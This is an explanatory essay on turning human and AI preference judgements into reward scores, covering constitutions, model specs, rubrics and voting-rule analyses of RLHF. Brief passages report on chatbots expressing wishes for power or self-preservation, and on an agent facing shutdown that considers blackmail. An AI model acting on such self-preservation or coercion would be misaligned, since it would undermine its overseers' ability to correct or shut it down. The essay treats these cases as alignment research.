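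Even a more varied set of replies may not include the one a labeller wants. A model asked for replies that reflect diverse values might answer the expenses question with a loyal reply, an honest one and a cautious one, but none that includes the one-week deadline. What counts as diverse also depends on the model that writes the replies.

Labellers can supply some of the missing information by explaining their choices, as they did for 44 per cent of the comparisons in Community Alignment. *From Weights to Words* (2026) calls simple choices between two replies "informationally sparse" and describes a method that collects people's reasons and uses language models to condense them into a few named dimensions. In the expenses case, a sentence of explanation could reveal that a labeller suspected an honest mistake or wanted to give the friend a deadline. But people may also construct their reasons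 on the spot, so an explanation is further evidence of why they made a choice, not proof.

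## Written principles applied by a language model

A developer can write down principles for choosing between replies and have a language model apply them, instead of asking labellers to explain their choices afterwards. Researchers call this AI feedback. It costs far less than hiring people, and anyone who has the text can see what standard the developer meant to set. But the principles contain many words like "honest" and "ethical", and each choice depends on how the language model interprets them.

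### From a sentence to a label

The best-known version comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used it in two stages. In the first stage, a chatbot drafted replies to provocative prompts, criticised each draft against a principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, a language model replaced people in judging which replies were less harmful, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

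In the second stage, the policy writes two replies to a prompt. Another language model receives the conversation, one principle, and the two replies as options A and B. It assigns a probability to every possible next word. The researchers take the probabilities of "A" and "B", rescale them to add up to one, and use them as the label for that comparison. They then train a preference model on many of these labels together with the human comparisons, and continue as in ordinary RLHF.

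One of the principles reads: "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless." Suppose, in the £40 expenses case, option A advises talking to the friend first and option B advises reporting her openly. The labelling model gives A a probability of 0.42 and B a probability of 0.28, with the rest going to other words. The label for A is then 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6.

These numbers are invented, but they produce the same six-to-four split as the ten human labellers. The human split means that four people preferred reporting, while the label gives the relative probability that one network assigns to one continuation of a text. The principle does not explain that probability either. "Harmless" could refer to the friend's job or the employer's money, and "honest" could mean that the reply is truthful or that it recommends honest dealing. The principle also does not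 rank its three adjectives.

The researchers also had the labelling model reason step by step before it answered. Its probabilities then came out close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. A near-certain preference of 0.99 and a mild one of 0.65 therefore both become 0.6. The strength of such a label depends partly on this limit, which is not in the constitution.

The labelling model applied one principle at a time rather than weighing them all together. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model "pulls one of these principles each time" it compares two replies. Over many comparisons, the effects of the principles average out. Suppose the label for talking first is 0.8 under a principle about loyalty and 0.3 under a principle about honesty. If each principle comes up equally often, the average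 is 0.55, and the preference model learns to favour talking first slightly. If the list has three similar principles about honesty and one about loyalty, the average drops to (0.8 + 3 × 0.3) / 4, or about 0.43, and the preference model learns to favour reporting instead. Repeating a point for emphasis therefore gives it more weight, perhaps without the author meaning it to.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

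In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked how short a constitution could be. They studied chatbots that express troubling wishes, such as a desire for power or self-preservation. Human feedback can miss these wishes because a polite reply may contain them. The researchers first used principles aimed at specific traits, and AI feedback based on these principles effectively prevented chatbots from expressing them. They then trained chatbots with a preference model based on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

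The largest models generalised well from that one-sentence principle. The chatbots were harmless and stated no interest in power, although the principle does not mention power. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm, so Kundu and colleagues concluded that both general and specific principles are useful.

A developer can therefore leave a broad term undefined and still get sensible labels, at least where the model's training text mostly agrees. For example, few people have written that humanity would benefit from chatbots that want power. But thoughtful people who want what is best for humanity could give either piece of advice about the expenses claim. A labelling model would still produce a number, based on whatever associations it had learned in pretraining between friendship, fraud and the good of humanity. The success of the short constitution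 is evidence that large models have absorbed widely shared judgements, but it doesn't show how they handle disputed ones.

More recent work suggests that developers benefit from being specific about the values they intend and giving reasons for them. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a study in which Chloe Li and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained models on documents explaining intended values before training them on examples of behaviour. In one experiment, one model was first trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and an identical model on documents that attributed them to affordability. Both were then trained on the same examples of those preferences. Afterwards, the first model leaned towards pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products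 in art and fashion.

A policy can learn different lessons from the same recorded choices, depending on the reasons given with them. Without reasons, a policy that learns to recommend talking first might generalise to favouring loyalty or to treating small sums as unimportant.

Li's team also compared ways of writing the document. Explaining the values behind the rules worked better than listing rules alone, and concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human". The second result seems to conflict with the success of "do what's best for humanity", but Kundu and colleagues used that principle to label comparisons, whereas Li's team trained models on documents about the principles. Li's team had not tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, and studied only one type of misbehaviour, in which an AI agent facing shutdown considers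 harmful acts such as blackmail.

### When principles conflict

A longer list of principles creates more opportunities for them to conflict. Buyl and colleagues compare labellers to judges, who must apply general legal principles to cases that lawmakers did not foresee. They call the freedom this leaves labellers "alignment discretion" and develop a way to measure it.

For each comparison and each of 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", GPT-4o chose the reply that better fitted the principle, or neither. The principles conflict if some support one reply and some support the other, agree if all those that support a reply support the same one, and give no guidance if none supports either. In the expenses comparison, the principles would conflict if the list included both loyalty and honesty. A list about racism, cruelty and conspiracy theories would probably give no guidance,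 and the labeller could choose either reply without contradicting it.

Buyl and colleagues applied the method to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public collection of safety comparisons. The principles conflicted in only about 15 to 20 per cent of comparisons. Where the principles agreed, the researchers counted how often a labeller chose the reply the principles did not favour, and called such choices arbitrary.

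Where principles conflicted, they counted which one the labeller's choice matched. If loyalty and honesty conflict in 50 comparisons and a labeller sides with honesty in 35, honesty wins 70 per cent of the time. From all the pairs, the researchers calculated a priority *w* for each principle, much as chess federations calculate players' ratings from their games:

P(honesty wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*ₕ − *w*ₗ))

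Here *w*ₕ and *w*ₗ are the priorities of honesty and loyalty. A 70 per cent winning rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between them. Ranking the principles by priority let the researchers compare one labeller's order with another's.

Human labellers on the Anthropic data gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle always took priority. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, as expected when the task was to choose the less harmful reply.

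The table shows how often each labeller went against principles that agreed, and what share of pairs of principles it ranked in the opposite order to the human labellers. All figures are percentages.

| Labeller | Against agreeing principles: Anthropic data | Against agreeing principles: PKU data | Opposite order to humans: Anthropic data | Opposite order to humans: PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
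| People | 28.9 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Preference model built from Llama-3 8B | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Preference model built from Mistral-7B | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

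"Arbitrary" is too harsh a word for the human labellers' results. The labellers had never seen these 21 principles. Agreement among the principles could also rest on just one of them, with the other 20 giving no guidance. And GPT-4o decided what each principle supported, so a person who went "against" the principles may only have disagreed with GPT-4o about what counts as cruel. GPT-4o's role in interpreting the principles also explains its near-perfect result, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge.

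The preference models reproduced people's priorities fairly well, but the chatbots trained with them did not. Llama-3 ranked 69 per cent of pairs in the opposite order to people before RLHF and 71 per cent afterwards, so the training brought it no closer. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human priorities on to a policy. Their test has a weakness, because they asked the finished chatbots to pick the better of two replies and did not examine the replies the chatbots wrote. Small models can be poor judges, and Llama-3's 67 per cent is worse than chance.

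GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mostly ranked supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views at the top, unlike the human labellers. The researchers had asked the models which reply was better without showing them the principles. A developer who replaced its crowdworkers with one of these models would have changed the priorities in its data, even if it kept the same vague question.

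### Claude's constitution

Developers now publish much longer documents than the 2022 list. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) reads more like an essay addressed to the model. Anthropic writes that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It also gives reasons for most of what it asks of the model.

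Anthropic's written principles deliberately leave the central moral words undefined. Anthropic uses "good", "wise" and "ethical" to mean whatever people ordinarily mean by them. This policy is sensible for words that people use in the same way, but people dispute the ordinary meaning of a contested concept, so the model is left to deal with the dispute.

Anthropic is far more definite about honesty. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it talks to, and this includes white lies that many people consider kind. Anthropic treats integrity largely as a professional standard, and suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. It does not define common sense, but as a strong default it wants Claude to keep to basic values that most people share, and to treat a conclusion in serious conflict with them as a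 sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

These passages determine much of how Claude should speak but little of what it should advise about the expenses. Claude must not pretend to the user that the expense claim was legitimate. But a conscientious accountant and a conscientious social worker could both pass the professional test and still give different advice, and most people value both loyalty and fair dealing.

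When Anthropic released the constitution, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies, so AI feedback remains part of the process. Outsiders do not have those rankings and cannot look up how Claude ranked two defensible replies to a case like the expenses claim.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 so that people could "understand and discuss the practical choices" in shaping a model's behaviour (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). The goals listed in the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

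On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Neither integrity nor common sense is among them, though OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier edition, compared the model to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps users make their own best decisions. Care may be the new edition's closest equivalent to common sense. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes following relevant social and professional norms and attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Honesty means being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty.

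OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives models' judgement a limited role. It calls on them to "exercise good judgment" where instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A model should not decide in private what somebody "really" wants. It can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

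OpenAI has also rejected the approach that Kundu and colleagues tested, at least as a rule for the finished model. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, states that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Instead, a chain of command determines whether an instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user takes priority.

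A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions, but the user in the expenses case has given no instructions and is asking for advice. The new edition would probably favour a reply that explains what each option involves and leaves the choice to her. That standard is defensible, but it is also a value judgement, since some people would say that a good friend tells you plainly what to do.

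One of OpenAI's examples is close to this case. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes a user who tells ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The example rules out the model lying for money, but doesn't cover how to treat a friend who has already told such a lie.

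In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the five values are good but often conflict. He thinks many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases because several considerations already settle their answers. He also regrets that OpenAI removed passages on loving humanity and being curious under the heading of style guidance. He thinks the Spec is still a set of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character.

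OpenAI discloses less about how it uses the document in training. Its paper *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes teaching models the text of the company's safety rules and using another model, which could see the relevant rules, to score replies during reinforcement learning. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said with the 2026 edition that current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and that it was exploring new training methods. It has promised to share results later.

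### Scoring replies with a rubric

Since 2025, many developers have moved from general principles to rubrics, which are checklists for marking a reply. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues gave each prompt its own checklist. A language model decides whether the reply meets each item, and the score is the weighted share of items met:

score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

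Each *c* is 1 if the reply meets the item and 0 if not, and each *w* is the item's weight. This score can replace a preference model's score in reinforcement learning.

A rubric for the expenses question might give 4 points to a reply that does not help anyone hide the false claim, 2 for giving the friend a chance to correct it, and 2 for letting the employer know. Talking to the friend first meets the first two items and reporting meets the first and third, so each scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75. If the author raises the second item to 3 points, talking first scores 7 out of 9 (0.78) and reporting scores 6 out of 9 (0.67). The value judgement is now a single number that anyone with the rubric can find and dispute.

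That advantage disappears if nobody fixes the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judging model the whole checklist and had it produce one overall score, and this version gave their best results on medical questions. A developer who cares mainly about performance may therefore prefer to let the model weigh the items implicitly.

Rubrics can also reward qualities they don't list. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had its Kimi K2 model compare its own replies using rubrics that covered clarity, fluent conversation and objectivity, and that forbade opening with praise for the user. The *Kimi K2* report (2025) warned that these rubrics might favour confident replies even where a question was ambiguous or subjective. The 2026 experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues points to the same risk, since scoring instructions that stressed empathy and support increased inappropriate agreement.

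### What outsiders can inspect

Supporters argue that written principles make the value judgement visible, which is clearly true in one respect. Mowshowitz could compare two editions of the Model Spec line by line and object to particular deletions, which nobody can do with the unspoken standards of 30 crowdworkers. The public can also respond to a published text, as in the survey that OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares with the Spec.

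The objection to written principles is that their text does not determine the labels. When a developer switches to a newer labelling model, that model may label different replies as "honest" or "harmless", and someone reading the unchanged constitution would not see the difference. Buyl and colleagues therefore argue that a set of principles is not by itself a way to steer a model. They think principles are more useful for analysing labellers' choices.

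Their experiments support part of this objection by showing that models and people set different priorities when nobody tells them which principle matters more. They do not show that two models would apply the same sentence differently, because only GPT-4o applied the principles. Researchers could test this by having several models apply one principle to the same comparisons.

Human labellers' interpretations are hidden too, and in some ways a model's is easier to study. A researcher can give a labelling model the expenses case a thousand times with small changes, such as £4,000 instead of £40 or "colleague" instead of "friend", and see how the probabilities change. She cannot do this with a crowdworker. Asking the model to explain itself is a weaker test, since its explanation may not describe what produced the probability.

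Such tests need the labelling model, the exact prompt and the rule for choosing principles, and developers seldom publish all three for their current chatbots. In Coyne's terms, the labelling model is meant to extend its designers' judgement, so they should be able to say whether it answered as they would have. They could publish its labels for a few hundred disputed cases and mark the ones they would overrule.

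## How disagreement among labellers becomes one score

The developer has to turn the comparisons into scores, whether people or a language model made them. The usual method assumes that labellers all understand the quality being measured in the same way, and treats their disagreement as random error. That is reasonable if they are checking arithmetic, but in the £40 expenses case, the six who favoured talking first and the four who favoured reporting openly may have disagreed without either group making a mistake. Researchers have examined what the standard formula does with real disagreement by using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

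### The Bradley–Terry model

Most preference models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeller will choose one reply over the other:

P(*y* beats *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

Here *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*) are the scores of replies *y* and *z*, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent.

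Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It does so by minimising a quantity called the loss, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as follows:

*L* = Σ ln(1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)))

In this formula, *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ is the reply the labeller chose, *y*⁻ is the reply she rejected, and ln is the natural logarithm. The symbol Σ means a sum over all comparisons. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the chosen reply scores much higher than the rejected one, and a lot if it scores much lower.

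Let *d* be the score for talking first minus the score for reporting openly. Six labellers chose the first and four chose the second, so the loss is

*L* = 6 ln(1 + e^−*d*) + 4 ln(1 + e^*d*)

With no gap, the loss is 6.93. With a gap of 2 it rises to 9.27, because the model then assigns far too little probability to the choice that four labellers made. The loss is lowest, at 6.73, when *d* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At that gap the formula predicts that 60 per cent of labellers will choose talking first, which matches the actual share. A real network fits all its comparisons with one set of parameters, so its gap for a particular prompt may differ from the value that minimises the loss for that prompt alone.

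Now suppose that each of the ten labellers is torn, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing talking first. The expected vote is again six to four, and the fitted gap is again 0.41. The score is therefore the same whether ten people are mildly inclined to one side or two groups firmly disagree.

More information from each person can separate the two cases. If the ten labellers judged the same pair twice, having forgotten their first answers, nobody in the firmly divided group would switch, while about 48 per cent of the torn group would. Halpern and colleagues report theoretical results showing that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but that two can under fairly mild conditions. The time a labeller takes to decide may also indicate how strongly she feels.

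### From a small gap to near certainty

The next step can turn a modest gap into an almost uniform answer. In RLHF, an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

average score − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*₀)

Here *π* is the policy after training, *π*₀ is the policy it started from, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the policy's probabilities have not changed and grows as they move apart. If training finds the best possible policy, the probability of each reply is

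*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies a reply's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score, and a smaller *β* makes that factor grow faster.

Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to recommend talking first or reporting openly. If *β* is 1, the trained policy recommends talking first 60 per cent of the time, the same as that reply's share of the vote. If *β* is 0.5, the figure is 69 per cent. If *β* is 0.1, dividing by it multiplies the score gap by ten, which raises the odds from 1.5:1 to about 58:1. The policy then recommends talking first about 98 per cent of the time, even though four labellers in ten preferred reporting openly.

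The result also depends on the policy's starting point. With *β* at 0.1, a policy that began with a 10 per cent chance of recommending talking first would end at about 87 per cent, while one that began at 1 per cent would end at 37 per cent. An engineer might choose *β* to keep the chatbot fluent, but that choice also affects how often users hear the minority's advice. Halpern and colleagues call the narrowing of a policy's replies under strong optimization "preference collapse" and cite evidence that it can amplify majority views.

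### Average wins and the Borda count

With only two replies, the one that most labellers prefer gets the higher score. This isn't guaranteed with three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training ranks replies by the average rate at which each one beats the others. Voting theorists call this rate the Borda count.

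Suppose a language model also writes a third reply to the expenses question, advising the user to report her friend anonymously. Sixty per cent of labellers prefer talking first to reporting openly, and reporting openly to reporting anonymously. The other forty per cent prefer reporting openly to reporting anonymously, and reporting anonymously to talking first. The table shows how often each reply wins.

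| Reply | Against talking first | Against reporting openly | Against reporting anonymously | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk first | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Report openly | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Report anonymously | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Labellers prefer talking first to each of the other options by 60 to 40, but reporting openly has the highest average win rate and so gets the highest score. If the three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting score for reporting openly is about 0.31 higher than the score for talking first. With *β* at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would recommend reporting openly about 95 per cent of the time, although most labellers preferred talking first.

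This happens because one set of scores has to fit all three comparisons. Everyone preferred open reporting to anonymous reporting, and the model can only come close to that result by giving open reporting a high score. It then predicts that 58 per cent of labellers will prefer open reporting to talking first, when only 40 per cent do. At the lowest loss, the errors for each reply cancel out, so its average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

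Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed unlimited data, a model free to give each reply any score, and equal sampling of all pairs. In this example, the last assumption affects which reply scores highest. Suppose the developer draws the two replies in each comparison at random, with talking first and reporting openly drawn equally often. Talking first scores highest if anonymous reporting makes up less than a fifth of the replies drawn. Above a fifth, reporting openly scores highest, even though no labeller's preferences have changed.

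Near-duplicates can have the same effect. If a language model tends to write many versions of the anonymous advice, nearly all labellers prefer reporting openly to each of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others in the set. To use it, a developer has to decide which replies count as similar. "Tell her you will report it tomorrow" could count as a version of talking first or of reporting openly, and this choice may affect the scores.

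### Whether ranking by average wins is a mistake

One could defend the Borda result in the expenses case because nobody ranked reporting openly last, whereas talking first was the worst option for 40 per cent of labellers. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the rule favours widely acceptable replies over those that a narrow majority prefers. Critics object that it also favours bland replies over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) stresses a different objection, that Borda can fail to select an option that beats every rival head to head.

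A developer can change the outcome without asking the labellers anything new. One common data-cleaning step is to keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. Talking first wins two contests, reporting openly wins one and reporting anonymously wins none, so talking first now ranks highest and the advice is reversed. Changing the training loss can also change the outcome, since *Differential Voting* (2026) found that different losses reproduce different voting rules.

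How a developer assigns comparisons to labellers also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that standard training does follow the majority preference in each pair if only one labeller judges that pair. The "majority" is then one person, who may hold the minority view. OpenAI collected most of its InstructGPT comparisons with one labeller per pair.

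Borda also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose the 60 per cent who favour talking first claim to prefer anonymous reporting to open reporting. Open reporting's average win rate then falls from 0.7 to 0.4, anonymous reporting's rises to 0.5, and talking first wins with 0.6. Crowdworkers seldom know how others are choosing, so misreporting is probably a bigger risk where an organised group of users can rate replies. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to misreport. Its main example is random dictatorship, which adopts the preferences of one randomly chosen labeller. Labellers can't gain by lying under that rule, but the result depends on who is drawn.

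Neither Borda nor majority rule directly accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. The well-off customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. To use invented numbers, suppose 80 out of 100 students each lose 1 point from reading about the grant and the other 20 each gain 10. Mentioning it would produce a net gain of 120 points, but the students would vote against it by 80 to 20.

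Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it collects. Standard training recovers it under some conditions, for example when differences between people amount to the same kind of random noise for every reply. Asking people for numerical ratings would in principle capture how much they care, but such ratings can be unstable. Giving weight to strong feelings also lets the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

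### What a single scale assumes

Using one number for each reply requires several assumptions that developers seldom state. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces them through the history of philosophy, economics and control engineering. Some are explicit premises in the research literature: that people have preferences, that any preference can be measured as a quantity, that a higher measured reward means better behaviour, and that a best solution exists. These were fairly safe for the engineering problems that researchers developed reinforcement learning to solve. An engineer can tell when a machine is using as little energy as possible, but no comparable measurement shows that advice about a friend is as good as it can be.

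Other assumptions come from common practice. Developers assume that choices between pairs can adequately represent human values, that changes in people's preferences over time do not matter much, and that one model can represent many people by adding up and comparing what each of them wants. They also assume that all the finished model's preferences come from the comparisons, although some come from the base model.

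The usual justification for a numerical scale is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that numbers can represent a person's choices between uncertain prospects if those choices are consistent in certain ways. For example, somebody who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. But the theorem concerns one person, and a group can fail this requirement even if every member meets it.

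Suppose three equally large groups rank the expenses replies in these orders:

- talk first, report openly, report anonymously
- report openly, report anonymously, talk first
- report anonymously, talk first, report openly

Two-thirds of people then prefer talking first to reporting openly, two-thirds prefer reporting openly to reporting anonymously, and two-thirds prefer reporting anonymously to talking first. Each reply has an average win rate of 0.5, so standard training gives all three the same score. The preference model would predict an even split in every comparison, although each has a clear majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that, for general preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the number of labellers grows. Real labellers may share enough values to make cycles less common than that.

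Lambert, Gilbert and Zick also cite impossibility theorems, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's in 1950, which show that no method of combining preferences can satisfy every standard of fairness at once. One way around these theorems is to assume that we can compare how much different people gain or lose. A developer would then have to decide how many users with a mild preference for tact outweigh one user with a strong preference for candour.

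### Standards that standard training can fail

Social choice theorists evaluate voting rules by stating minimum standards, called axioms, and proving which rules meet them. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested the standard training method against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of replies, and the preference model can produce that ranking, it does so.

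The usual training method fails the second standard in the example with three replies. Majorities prefer talking first to reporting openly, and reporting openly to reporting anonymously, but the method gives reporting openly the highest score. It does satisfy Pareto optimality as long as the model can give each reply any score, because a reply that everyone prefers to another must also have a higher average win rate.

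That safeguard disappears when the model has to generalise. Ge and colleagues studied preference models that score each reply as a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. This resembles training only the last layer of a preference model and keeping the base model fixed. They proved that, with the Bradley–Terry loss and many other losses, such a model can give the lower score to the reply that every labeller prefers.

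A preference model can get a unanimous comparison wrong because it uses the same weights for every comparison. Suppose one feature measures politeness, and all ten labellers prefer the politer of two otherwise identical replies. The data also contain thousands of comparisons on which labellers disagree, and in which politeness varies along with many other things. The weights that best fit those comparisons may include a slightly negative one for politeness. The model would then score the politer reply lower, even though all ten labellers preferred it.

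Ge and colleagues proved that a preference model can overrule labellers who all agree, but they did not show how often real models do so. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) have since extended the result to more flexible models. Halpern and colleagues also say that unanimous votes are rare in practice, but that a method that can ignore one fails a standard that every ordinary voting rule meets.

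Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms, by combining Copeland's count of head-to-head wins with a requirement to respect unanimous choices. They worked with complete rankings and fixed features, which makes the rule hard to apply directly to a large chatbot. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the drawbacks of imposing the two axioms.

### How much benefit can be lost

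A preference model can fail an axiom in theory and still serve people well on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines "distortion" as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit users could have got to the average benefit they get from a trained policy. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users might receive only half the benefit available.

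Gölz and colleagues assumed that each reply gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1, and that each user chooses between replies according to her own Bradley–Terry formula. A number *η* (the Greek letter eta) indicates how reliably people choose the reply that benefits them more. If *η* is 1, a person who gets the full benefit from one reply and nothing from the other chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time. If *η* is 5, she does so more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

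(*η*/2) × (1 + e^−*η*) / (1 − e^−*η*)

This is about 1.08 when *η* is 1 and about 2.5 when *η* is 5. People who choose more reliably reveal less about how strongly they feel, because they choose much the same way whether the benefit is moderate or large.

An invented example shows how the information is lost. Let *η* be 5, and suppose that one user in ten gets a benefit of 1 from reply A and nothing from reply B. The other nine get nothing from A and 0.044 from B. The average benefit is 0.1 for A and 0.04 for B, so A is about two and a half times better. But the nine choose B only slightly more often than A, while the tenth nearly always chooses A, so overall each reply wins half the time. If A is one of many replies and the others are all like B, no method can identify A from the comparisons.

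Even without a penalty for leaving the starting point, standard RLHF can have a distortion of about *η* when *η* is large, which is twice this minimum. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with *η*, and with some ways of pairing replies it has no limit. In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, DPO is equivalent to RLHF, so it has the same problem.

The worst cases arise when labellers compare replies that the policy would hardly ever write. Suppose most comparisons involve one very popular reply that the policy almost never produces. The scores of the other replies then mainly reflect how they fare against that one. This can be a poor guide to how they compare with each other, even though they are the only ones the policy is realistically able to produce. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF can be when labellers compare replies written by the policy itself.

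These figures are theoretical limits, and nobody has measured a distortion of that size in a working chatbot. They also depend on treating a benefit of 1 to one user as equal to a benefit of 1 to another, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick question this kind of comparison between people.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from single comparisons. Instead of scoring individual replies, it trains the policy to be preferred at least half the time against any rival policy. In the example with three replies and a 60 per cent majority, it would always recommend talking first if there were no penalty. If majorities form a cycle, it varies its answers, so each of the three groups in the cycle would get its preferred reply a third of the time. Two value judgements remain. A bare majority can still decide every answer, and when no reply has a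 majority over all the others, users with the same question get conflicting advice by chance. Someone who thinks integrity requires giving everyone the same judgement would object to the conflicting advice.

### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the preference model but trained it to give each reply a range of possible scores, with a probability for each score, which they call distributional preference learning. The range is narrow when labellers agree about a reply and wide when they disagree. In the expenses case, a developer could see from the ranges that the replies are controversial, which a single gap of 0.41 doesn't show.

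The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons from 2022, half of which record the more helpful reply and half the more harmless one. The models' input did not include which criterion the labeller had used. In one version, the text of the replies explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness and 77 per cent when it covered only harmlessness. This fell to 53 per cent when the researchers mixed the two, which showed that the method had detected the conflict between the labellers' standards.

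The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each preference model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data did so 25.1 per cent of the time. A distributional model did so 32.1 per cent of the time when the researchers used its average scores, but 13.4 per cent when they used the level that only 1 per cent of the scores in each range fall below. The distributional model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

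Knowing the range therefore made the scores safer only once somebody decided to be cautious. Using the bottom of the range gives the strongest objectors something close to a veto. That is a sensible policy for instructions on building weapons, but for the expenses claim it would count against any reply that a few labellers found outrageous, even if most people thought it the best advice.

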